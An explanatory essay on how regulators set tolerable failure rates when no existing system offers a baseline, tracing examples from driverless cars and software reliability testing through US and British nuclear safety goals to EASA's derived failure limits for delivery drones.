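# Setting a tolerable failure rate when there is no existing system to compare with

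## What a baseline does, and what it means to lack one

A tolerable failure rate is the highest failure rate at which a decision-maker will allow people to use a system. Any complex machine sometimes fails, so whoever permits one accepts some failure rate, whether or not anyone writes it down. Regulators often set the rate by comparison with an incumbent baseline, which is the measured failure rate of the person, machine or process that the new system replaces. They require the new system to do at least as well.

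Self-driving cars suit this method. Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles with two aims (described in the law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the country's roads should be safer with the vehicles than without them. In the United States, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several cities, reports 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas is 3.77 per million miles.

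A police camera that checks every passer-by's face against a watchlist has no baseline. No officer ever did that job, so there is no earlier error rate to compare with the camera's, and someone must decide on other grounds how many innocent people it may flag.

A tolerable failure rate is harder to set without a baseline, and the missing number is only part of the reason. Even when a baseline exists, someone has to choose which number to use. Waymo compares its cars with everybody who drives in the area, including drunk and distracted drivers. Its researchers have also used a stricter comparison, with an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover, so there is no usable crash rate for them. The British standard of the careful and competent driver probably has the same problem.

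A baseline is also evidence that people have lived with a given rate of harm. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, put American road deaths at about one per 100 million miles driven, and Americans continue to drive. This is limited evidence that the rate is acceptable, because people tolerate it in order to get around. That doesn't mean they think the rate is right, still less that they would accept the same rate of deaths caused by a company's software.

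Finally, a baseline gives a regulator a reason to permit anything better. If a driverless car takes over a trip that a person would have driven, and crashes less often, fewer people get hurt, and a regulator who refuses the car has to justify the additional injuries. This argument applies only when the car replaces a human driver, and cheap robotaxis may lead to trips that nobody would otherwise have made. The British aim of safer roads overall accounts for those extra trips, because meeting it requires comparing the roads with driverless vehicles to the roads without them.

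### Three ways to lack a baseline

The clearest case of a missing baseline is a task that nobody did before, such as scanning a crowd. Systems that seem to replace people can also include such tasks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used robotic surgery as an example. Human surgery is quite failure-prone, so a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk, partly by performing operations that no human surgeon could. Those operations have no human failure rate to compare with the robot's.

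A baseline can also exist but cover different people from those the new system puts at risk. Suppose a drone replaces a delivery van. The risk moves from the van's driver and other road users to people in the gardens under the drone's route. These people are third parties, meaning that they bear the risk but neither use nor operate the system. Injuries may well fall overall, but the people in the gardens never lived with this risk before, and the van's safety record gives them no reason to accept it.

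A new system may also fail in new ways, which makes it harder to compare with the old one. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that even requiring a new computer not to increase risk is often ambiguous. In their example, an alarm can fail by staying silent in danger or by sounding when nothing is wrong, and its effect on safety depends on how often it does each and on how the operators respond. If a new model misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms, the old model's record isn't enough to show which is safer. Buyers usually want a new alarm to behave differently, but the comparison is easy only when it behaves almost exactly like the old one.

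In all these cases, having no system is still an alternative, with harms and benefits. Without the police camera, some wanted people walk past undetected, but no innocent person is stopped because of a false match. Decision-makers can and should compare having the system with having none, but this comparison doesn't give them an existing failure rate to use as a standard. If a new machine does the same job as an old one, the benefit of the job cancels out in the comparison. Without an old machine, someone must estimate that benefit and weigh it against a different kind of harm, often to different people.

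### The parts of a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of exposure, measured in units such as flight hours, faces scanned or attempts. Defining one requires choosing which events count as failures, how severe they must be, and which unit of exposure to use.

It can be hard to define which events a baseline should count. Waymo must report any physical contact that allegedly caused damage or injury, whereas the figures for human drivers come from police reports, and the American road safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Waymo corrects its injury benchmark for this. Classifiers, which are software that sorts inputs into categories, are harder still because they can fail in two ways. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied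 a monitor that decides when to overrule a self-driving car, and so can either intervene needlessly or miss a danger. In one of their scenarios, it fails once after roughly 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who separates the two kinds of failure may need about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who counts them together would ask for about a thousandth of that and be wrongly reassured.

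Waymo's advantage over human drivers also varies with crash severity. It is 82% for crashes with any reported injury and 95% for crashes with a serious injury or a death.

The unit of exposure can determine whether a system meets a safety limit. For example, a rule might allow one dangerous failure per 500,000 flight hours, and a landing aid might fail dangerously once in 100,000 landings and never at any other time. The aid would pass on ten-hour flights, where it would fail once per million hours, but on one-hour flights it would fail once per 100,000 hours, which is five times the limit. The danger to a passenger on any one flight would be the same in both cases. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour for real flight controls, because dangerous failures cluster at take-off and landing.

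For every million miles driven in 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo points out that if a company counts each of its own crashed cars and compares that rate with the lower figure, it will look much worse than it is.

A rate also means little until someone multiplies it by the total exposure. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even civil aviation's strict limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours leaves about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That figure is for one critical system, and an aircraft has many.

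### Who sets the number, and who has to prove it

A legislature can set the number, but in the 2024 Act the British Parliament set a standard in words and left the detail to ministers. Their draft uses five themes, including hazard perception and obeying traffic rules, to describe how a careful and competent driver behaves, according to the government's announcement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027.

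Regulators and standards bodies also set numbers. A company may decide for itself. Waymo, for example, uses its own safety framework to judge whether a software release is "safe enough", and treats its comparison with human drivers as a check after the event. An insurer can price the risk instead of setting a limit on it, and Bishop and colleagues suggest that a forecast of accident-free operation could help to set the premium. The people exposed to the risk seldom choose the figure, although the British government published deliberative research with members of the public, *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, in connection with its principles.

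Choosing a tolerable failure rate is a separate task from proving that a system meets it. In civil aviation, for example, the limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion, but Western regulators do not ask manufacturers to demonstrate statistically that design faults, including software faults, stay within it. They instead accept evidence that the developers followed high-quality practices. Littlewood and Strigini wrote of this arrangement that, since nobody can prove the low probability, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted".

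### How far testing can go

Nobody can prove by testing that a system's failure rate is zero, because a run without failures only puts an upper bound on the rate. Suppose a system with a true failure rate of *p* goes through *n* independent trials. The chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) for small *p*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. At that value, *pn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is very nearly 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

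Drone regulators adopted crewed aviation's target of no more than one failure in a million hours. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets it, a tester needs about three million hours without a failure, which is some 340 years for one machine running day and night. If the machine fails once, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours. Even a machine ten times better than the target has roughly a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in three million hours. By the same arithmetic, a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality, a figure Bishop and colleagues cite, to show with the same confidence that it kills no more often than the average American driver. Waymo's entire fleet took until mid-2026 to drive about that far.

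The rule also overstates the system's reliability if its assumptions fail. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) showed that assuming independent trials can make reliability claims extremely optimistic, because unreliable software may run for long periods without failing. Moving to a new setting also weakens the evidence. In a worked example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), adding 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios from one environment to 200 scenarios from a second raises confidence about the second only from 0.844 to 0.899.

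Two papers from 1993 drew the general conclusion. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. To see one failure at that rate, a tester would have to run one copy of the software for about 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. Finding and fixing bugs does not help enough, because the last bugs show up so rarely. For six experimental programs, they calculated that finding the final bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Running three separately written programs and taking a majority vote would help enormously if the programs failed independently, but when other researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would. Butler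 and Finelli disliked both of the options they saw left, which were to relax the requirement or to give up measuring it by experiment.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor updates an initial degree of belief on the evidence. An assessor who starts from ignorance and sees a system run for *t* hours without failure should give it only even odds of lasting another *t* hours. Confidence that a system will run for a billion hours without failure therefore requires either a billion hours of testing or a very strong belief beforehand. A developer's good record cannot justify that belief, because even if a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, the probability that the eleventh will also succeed is only 11/12. They concluded that there was no way to validate such extreme reliability in systems that depend on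 complex software.

Later work has moved the limit but not removed it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed their argument and stood by it, but denied having set a fixed numerical ceiling. They wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, which shifts the doubt to whether the simulator is right and its results are marked correctly. Doubt of this kind dominates the estimate when the claimed risk is very small. In a talk, Strigini (2025) gave the example of an assessor who is 90% sure that a risk is one in ten million but allows a 10% chance that it is one in a hundred. That assessor should believe the risk is about one in a thousand.

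The largest recent reduction in test runs comes from mathematical proof. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) use a solver to prove how a program behaves over whole regions of its inputs, then test only the remaining inputs. On programs whose failures are rare and concentrated in particular regions, this took up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling. Their tool requires a known pattern of use and a program that always gives the same output for the same input, so it is poorly suited to machine-learning systems operating in a city.

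Bishop and colleagues instead ask how likely a system is to get through its next period of operation without a mishap, which suits a gradual roll-out. If assessors start out 90% confident that a vehicle has no dangerous design fault, any mishap-free record supports about 94% confidence that a further period five times as long will also be mishap-free. The method still depends on that initial confidence. For a forecast period a hundred times longer than the record, 95% confidence requires 95% initial confidence, so the driving adds almost nothing.

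A gradual roll-out also exposes people to risk while the evidence is being collected. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that some systems might start under a less stringent requirement, provided that everyone treated this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk and did not overstate the technical evidence to justify it. An existing system's failure rate offers a natural upper limit for the trial period, but if there is no such system, someone has to choose that limit too.

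## Nuclear power: a fraction of the risks people already run

American regulators licensed dozens of nuclear power stations before they had a usable estimate of how often one would have a serious accident. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 called for "adequate protection" of the public but left the regulator to decide what that meant. Officials imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required several layers of protection. Until 1975 they had no method for calculating the risk that remained, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

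Coal was an alternative to nuclear power, but its record doesn't show how often a reactor core will melt, or how often people living nearby should have to tolerate a meltdown. A coal station does most of its harm steadily, through air pollution, while the main fear about a reactor is a single large release of radioactive material. Regulators therefore looked at the other risks in people's lives.

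### What past choices reveal

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed using existing statistics to estimate a tolerable level of risk. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, published in *Science*, he assumed that society had found roughly the right balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities by trial and error. If so, death statistics show what risks people accept, and a new technology can be held to the same standard. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference.

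Starr estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for a range of activities and compared them with a rough dollar value for the benefit. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose an activity, such as skiing, than when they have no choice, as with the electricity supply. The accepted risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He suggested that people judge other risks against the death rate from disease.

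The weakness is that, as with road deaths, people may put up with a risk without thinking it right. A miner in a town with one employer has little choice. People may also be unaware of the risk or want the government to lower it. Inferring the right level of risk from current behaviour also tends to justify whatever arrangements already exist.

Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say how much risk would be acceptable. The participants mostly judged current risks to be unacceptably high, and saw little systematic relation between existing risks and benefits. This is a problem for Starr's method, which assumes that society has already reached an acceptable balance between the two. Yet the risks they called acceptable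 did rise with the benefits, so they shared his view that more risk is acceptable in a more useful activity. Seventy-six civic-minded volunteers can't represent the country, and people can demand more safety in a questionnaire without giving anything up. Still, the two methods gave different answers, and a regulator who relied on either would have to explain why it was the right one.

### The 1986 safety goals

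In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Within two months the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, recommended that the agency consider setting numerical safety goals. It published a trial set of goals in 1980. The committee cited an estimate that pollution from a coal station would kill between 10 and 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours, which is a little more than a large station produces in a year. For the same output from a nuclear station, it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. It also wanted to give extra weight to accidents that killed many people at once.

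Others proposed quite different figures. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, suggested limiting the most exposed neighbour's risk of death to 1 in 100,000 a year. Starr, by then at the electricity industry's research institute, suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, which he equated with the risks people normally accept in routine living. He also suggested a far stricter design target, about a hundredth of the smallest risk everyone runs from natural hazards.

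The commission published a proposal in 1982, began a two-year trial in 1983 and issued its final policy in August 1986. The policy sets two qualitative goals. Nuclear power should impose "no significant additional risk to life and health" on individuals. Its risks to society should be comparable to or less than those of "viable competing technologies" for generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

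The commission then adopted two numerical objectives, both based on background risk, which is the risk of death or injury that people already run from all other causes:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation, including accidents, should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes.

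About 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year at the time, and 0.1% of that is 5 in 10 million. About 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, and 0.1% of that is 2 in a million. The NRC history lists both results as the yearly limits that designers of advanced reactors now use. Together, the limits allow a reactor to add about 2.5 in a million to an average close neighbour's yearly risk of death, which is a quarter of the trade association's figure and a fortieth of Starr's upper bound. The comparison is rough because the three proposals did not all use the same person's risk, but all were based on the idea that a reactor should add little to ordinary danger.

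The 1982 proposal averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of a plant. Distant residents would receive much smaller doses, so including them lowers the average and makes the objective easier to meet. The advisory committee preferred ten miles, and the final policy adopted that distance.

The goal about competing technologies comes closest to a comparison with an existing system, but it has no numerical objective of its own. The commission considered that the 0.1% ratio reflected both goals. This is hard to follow, because a fraction of all accident deaths doesn't measure the risks of coal. The advisory committee was divided over whether nuclear power should have to be safer than its competitors or only comparably safe. The standard would also change as competing technologies changed, since a reactor that compares well with coal may compare badly with a cleaner competitor.

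### From a neighbour's risk to a limit on the reactor

Inspections and tests cannot establish a risk as low as 5 in 10 million a year, so the NRC relies on probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the sequences of equipment failures and operator errors that could occur and estimate the chance of each. They work out which sequences would damage the core, how often the containment building would then fail and how much radioactive material would escape. Weather, evacuation and the local population determine how many people it would harm.

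The later steps are the least certain, and they differ from site to site, so the NRC set two frequency limits earlier in the chain. A reactor's core should suffer serious damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. A large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 years. A reactor that meets the first limit also meets the second if its containment fails in no more than one core-damage accident in ten.

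Multiplication shows how these accident frequencies relate to the health objectives. If a large early release happens once in 100,000 years, a plant meets the objective for prompt deaths as long as the release kills no more than 5% of the people within a mile. If core damage happens once in 10,000 years and routine emissions add very little, the plant meets the cancer objective as long as each accident gives the average person within ten miles no more than a 2% chance of dying of a resulting cancer. The health objectives therefore set a target level of safety, which is a maximum rate of harm that engineers can use to work out limits for parts of a system.

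The core-damage figure had other sources besides this calculation. In 1980, the advisory committee had already proposed a goal of one large-scale fuel melt in 10,000 years. It doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with high confidence, so it proposed a separate limit on the chance that a melt would lead to a large release. The trade association backed the same number for core damage so that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island would be decades apart across the expected fleet. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would average one core-damage accident a century.

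The 1986 policy also suggested that large releases should happen less often than once in a million years. NRC staff then spent several years trying to define "large release". They found in 1993 that any definition would make this limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to serve, and the commission let them stop.

### The British limits and the duty to go lower

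After a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk, so that public opinion could inform them. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), revised in 1992. It distinguishes a tolerable risk, which people live with to get some benefit but expect someone to keep reducing, from an acceptable risk, which they are content to leave as it is.

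The scheme has three bands. Above an upper limit, no ordinary benefit can justify the risk. Below a much lower level, the risk is "broadly acceptable", and the regulator need not ask for improvements. In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means it must pay for a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The closer a plant is to the upper limit, the more its operator must be willing to spend for a given improvement.

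HSE found that a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots ran a higher risk. HSE made 1 in 1,000 the upper limit for workers. It judged that the limit for the public, who had not chosen the risk, should be at least ten times lower, so it divided the workers' limit by ten to get 1 in 10,000. As a check, it observed that this "as it happens" matched the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

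The lower level, 1 in a million, is based on how people behave. HSE put the risk of electrocution at home at about that level, and noted that such a risk does not worry people or change what they ordinarily do, provided that they benefit and someone takes proper precautions.

HSE's starting point again uses Starr's method, this time applied to dangerous jobs, and it has the same problem. A miner's willingness to work is weak evidence of how much risk the miner's neighbour should bear. HSE also offered no calculation for the factor of ten. But the British scheme depends less on its exact limits than the American one, because the ALARP duty requires a plant that meets the upper limit to keep reducing its risk. If HSE set that limit somewhat too high, this duty would correct part of the error.

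Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into a later reactor at Hinkley Point, proposed a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for any large industrial plant and adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because new stations could broadly achieve it. HSE was open about basing the benchmark on what engineers could deliver as well as on what people accept.

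### The fraction-of-background argument, premise by premise

The American argument is simpler to state, and other industries could easily copy it:

1. People near a reactor already run a known yearly risk of dying in an accident or of cancer.
2. Adding a small enough fraction to that risk makes no significant difference to any of them.
3. One part in a thousand is small enough.
4. A regulator may permit a risk that makes no significant difference to each person, without each person's consent, for the sake of a public benefit.

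Starr's argument depends on people having accepted the risks they already run, so a survey in which they call those risks too high counts against it. The fraction argument avoids this objection because it depends only on the size of the background risk. Someone can be angry about road deaths and still agree that an extra thousandth of that risk would be hard to notice.

But the background figure is an average. HSE estimated that a British man of 20 had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within a year from any cause, against 1 in 65 for a man of 60. The same added risk is therefore about 17 times larger for the younger man, relative to the risk he already faces. Background risk also changes for reasons unrelated to reactors. If road deaths doubled, an allowance of 0.1% of the accident rate would rise, though nobody would have a new reason to tolerate radiation. Using fixed numbers, as the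 NRC does in practice, avoids this problem, but the numbers are then no longer tied to the background risk that was supposed to justify them.

The commission never derived the 0.1% figure. It explained that the ratio was low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern, and added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. Many industry commenters wanted 1%. If 100,000 people live within ten miles of a plant, the cancer objective permits an average of one death every five years at 0.1%, and would permit two a year at 1%. Each resident might well consider both risks negligible, so the commission's explanation rules out 50% but gives no reason to choose 0.1% over 1%.

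A stricter limit can also do harm. *Risk within Reason* argues that society puts too much weight on the risks of frontier technologies and on improbable but highly visible risks, and neglects familiar ones such as driving. The committee's estimate of coal deaths suggests that a tight limit on reactors could have left the public worse off if it had kept coal stations running. By 1990 the commission had reviewed a sample of plants and found that they appeared to do better than the objectives. The 0.1% ratio therefore seems to have been easy to meet in practice, but that doesn't show that it was the right limit.

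A more serious problem is that a rule that judges one plant at a time doesn't limit the total risk from several. If a chemical works, an airport and a gas terminal each add 0.1% to the same neighbourhood's risk, the residents bear all of it, and a thousand such additions would double the background risk. The advisory committee saw the same problem inside a reactor, and supported a principle that no single issue should use up more than about 10% of an objective, but nobody had a similar limit for a town. HSE came closer in 1988, when it suggested that a whole programme of modern reactors should cause no more than one considerable accident in 10,000 years. In 1992 it dropped the programme-wide limit and proposed one for each plant instead, because it could not know the risks of future designs and expected decisions to be made one station at a time.

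A small individual risk does not protect against a disaster either. With 100,000 neighbours, the cancer objective permits an average of 0.2 deaths a year. A plant could reach that average through small accidents that kill one person every five years, or through one accident in 10,000 years that kills 2,000. Both count the same under the objective. It would also allow ten times as many deaths around a plant with a million neighbours, because it limits the average risk per person regardless of how many people are exposed. The advisory committee wrote in 1985 that the cancer objective was not a societal risk goal.

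In 1997, NRC staff noted that Chernobyl had shown land contamination to be a major harm and that the policy had no goal for it. In 2000 they advised against a numerical goal because they could not predict such contamination well enough. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the staff offered to explore a policy on property damage, and most of the advisory committee supported the idea. In 2013 the commission chose to update its guidance on costs and benefits instead.

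HSE tried to judge the risk of nuclear disasters by comparing it with the risk from existing industry. It estimated that the industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, had about a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident causing more than 1,500 casualties. It calculated that a programme of 20 to 50 modern reactors would have a similar chance of killing some hundreds of people. This comparison at least takes into account the number of deaths and the combined risk from all the reactors. But the Canvey Island installations already existed, and HSE conceded that society might reasonably demand a lower risk from something it could still refuse.

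The remaining gap is that the 0.1% rule leaves out the public benefit in the last premise, so a useless machine would pass as easily as a useful one with the same risk. Starr's method included the benefit, and the British scheme does too, since HSE left Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks. Comparing a machine's risk with background risk can show that it would do little harm to each neighbour, but someone still has to decide whether the machine is worth having.

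### How regulators use the numbers now

The American goals have never been licensing limits. In 1990 the commission decided that the goals should guide its regulations in general, and that decisions about a particular plant should depend on whether the plant complied with those regulations. According to an NRC paper from 2000, the policy "was not a regulation" but influenced later rules.

When the NRC wants owners to improve existing plants beyond adequate protection, it has to show a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost, and it uses the core-damage figure to screen proposals. An owner whose plant exceeds the core-damage or early-release figure may generally propose only changes that do not increase the risk. As of August 2025, the policy statement had not changed since 1986.

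The commission has been reluctant to tighten its numerical safety goals for new reactors. In 1990 it praised the industry for setting itself a goal of one core-damage accident in 100,000 years, but declined to require it. In 2020 it told its staff that the existing goals were an acceptable minimum standard for new designs.

The newest American rule gives developers more say in setting risk targets. On March 25, 2026, the NRC announced Part 53, a licensing framework meant to suit many kinds of reactor, according to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*. It is optional, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that the older routes remain open. ANS's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that officials changed a proposal about health objectives before issuing the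 final rule. Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* explains that applicants propose their own measures of overall risk and the levels their plants should meet. Their analyses should also cover accidents involving several reactor modules at once, which deals with one version of the adding-up problem. The NRC still has to judge each proposal, and the 1986 figures are an obvious starting point for applicants.

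The NRC's rules may change further. Executive Order 14300 directed the agency to modernise them, and *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal on reactor licensing. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports that the planned changes to licensing and oversight would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants.

Guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now licenses reactors, states that tolerability is still central to its framework. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has extended the nuclear scheme to the full range of workplace risks. Designers also use the scheme's lower level of risk, called "broadly acceptable", as a target, although it was meant to mark the point where the regulator could stop asking for improvements. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results* shows that the "broadly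 acceptable" figures were the design objectives for the UK EPR, a large reactor.

The two countries may soon differ more on the duty to go below a limit. In July 2026 the NRC proposed new rules on routine radiation exposure. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the proposal keeps the existing dose limits and the model in which harm rises in a straight line with dose. But the commission wants to drop a 50-year-old principle of minimising exposure, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026). In a straight-line model every dose carries some risk, so a dose just under the limit is only slightly less harmful than one just over it. Without a duty to go lower, choosing the right limit would matter much more.

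## Drones: a target taken from crewed aircraft

Aviation has recorded its accidents for decades, but few of those figures can serve as a baseline for delivery drones. *Assessing the Risks of Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (US National Academies, 2018) notes that safety assessments of crewed aircraft concentrate on the crew and passengers, because they run a much greater risk than anyone on the ground. A drone has nobody on board, so its failures endanger people on the ground and in other aircraft.

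Some drones take over a job from a crewed aircraft. For example, a drone may replace a helicopter for inspecting power lines. Helicopter accidents mostly harm the people on board, so the helicopter's safety record is a good reason to remove the crew, but it doesn't help much in deciding how often a drone can be allowed to fall on a passer-by.

Regulators have used a borrowed baseline for drones, which is a failure rate taken from a similar activity and applied to a system that has no existing equivalent. They looked at how often crewed aircraft crash, collide or kill people on the ground, and reasoned that drones should do so no more often. This approach has produced several different limits, and some are 100 times stricter than others.

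### Who decides what in Europe

The European Union's Regulation 2019/947 requires operators of riskier drone flights to assess the risk and aim for a level of safety equivalent to crewed aviation's. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of national aviation regulators, expressed that target in numbers in its Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a ten-step method for judging a planned flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted version 2.5 of SORA in 2025 as an acceptable way to comply. An operator works through the steps and collects the evidence, and a national authority decides whether to authorise the flights.

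The targets appear in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025):

- On the ground, drones should cause fewer than one death per million flight hours.
- Where pilots mainly avoid each other by keeping watch, as in most uncontrolled airspace, there should be fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours.
- Where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, the target is one mid-air collision per billion flight hours.

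EASA chose these values so that drones would pose no greater risk to third parties than crewed aviation does, a level of risk it says people see as "socially acceptable".

The two air targets differ by a factor of 100, which roughly offsets the difference in how many people a collision could kill. If every collision killed everyone in the crewed aircraft, one collision per 10 million hours with a light aircraft carrying two people would mean 0.2 deaths per million hours. One per billion hours with an airliner carrying 150 would mean 0.15. Neither target covers collisions between two drones, which EASA expects a later version of SORA to address.

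The ground target is the same over a city as over open country, but the permitted rate of loss of control differs. SORA scores the ground risk from the drone's size and speed and the density of people below, and the air risk from how often the drone is likely to meet other aircraft. Operators can improve their scores, for example by flying at quieter times or softening the impact of a crash. The two scores together determine an assurance level from I to VI. Each level sets a maximum rate of loss of control and how strictly the operator must meet 17 objectives on matters such as design, maintenance and training.

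Loss of control covers any situation whose outcome "highly relies on providence", including crashes and flyaways (when a drone leaves its route and the pilot cannot bring it back). One commenter on EASA's rules pointed out that SORA expects about 1,000 losses of control for every death at level III, but only ten at level V. To meet the same target, a level III drone may therefore lose control once in 1,000 hours, but a level V drone only once in 100,000 hours.

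### From a death rate to a limit on each failure

Engineers can't design a motor controller to cause less than one death per million hours, so they need a limit on the rate of the failure itself. An explanatory note to EASA's *Comment-Response Document* on its safety rules for the two highest levels gives the derivation of the limit for those levels. The document followed a consultation in 2024.

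EASA began with the ground target and the loss-of-control rate that SORA allows at each level. It assumed that technical failures cause 10% of losses of control and divided that share equally among ten failure conditions. A failure condition is one way the drone's systems can fail dangerously, such as a complete loss of power.

| Step in the calculation, per flight hour | Level V | Level VI |
|---|---|---|
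| Deaths on the ground | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Losses of control from all causes | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Share due to technical failures | 10% | 10% |
| Losses of control from technical failures | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Number of catastrophic failure conditions | 10 | 10 |
| Limit for each failure condition | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |

The limit for each failure condition is (*T* ÷ *f*) × *s* ÷ *n*, where *T* is the target death rate, *f* is the chance that a loss of control kills someone, *s* is the technical share and *n* is the number of failure conditions. At level VI, *f* is 1, because SORA assumes that every loss of control kills at least one person. At level V, *f* is 0.1. One sentence in EASA's note describes this as a one-in-ten chance that nobody dies, but the figures are consistent only with a one-in-ten chance that somebody dies.

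EASA still classes a loss of control at level V as catastrophic in most cases, because it does not consider a death unexpected when the chance of one is 10%. An operator can have a particular failure classed as less severe by showing that it will not kill anyone.

The weakest number in the calculation is the 10% of losses of control attributed to technical failures. A drone depends more on automation than a crewed aircraft does, and its remote crew can do less to rescue it. EASA acknowledged that the share may therefore be higher for drones, but kept 10% because "there is currently no data available to substantiate a different proportion".

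EASA called 10% a conservative choice, and it is conservative for the equipment. If the true share were 50%, the same target would allow each technical failure to happen five times as often. But the remaining 90% of the allowance covers other causes, such as mistakes by the operator's staff, and a strict limit on the equipment doesn't reduce those.

The assumed number of failure conditions could cause an error in the other direction. Ten is the traditional assumption for light aircraft, and EASA accepted that a complex drone may have more. A level V drone with 30 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would lose control through technical failures three times as often as the calculation allows. EASA argued that the two errors probably occur together, because a drone with more ways to fail will also have a larger share of its accidents caused by technical failure. If that share tripled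 to 30% and the number of conditions tripled to 30, the limit for each condition would stay the same. This argument is reasonable, but the two numbers may not rise at the same rate.

Several of the twelve commenters in the consultation called the limits arbitrary and too strict compared with those for crewed aircraft. EASA kept the limits and promised to review them when it has more accident data.

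Demonstrating a limit of 1 in 100 million by testing alone would take about 300 million failure-free hours, so developers rely mainly on analysis and careful development processes. EASA told one commenter that its method does not give enough guidance for showing that machine-learning components meet their safety objectives.

### The airliner calculation and a looser rule for drones

EASA's calculation has the same form as an older one for airliners, whose systems should suffer a catastrophic failure no more than once per billion flight hours. In the National Academies' account, that figure is derived from a catastrophic accident rate of about one per million flights. System faults account for 10% of those accidents, and an airliner has 100 failure conditions. Multiplying the accident rate by 10% and dividing by 100 gives one in a billion.

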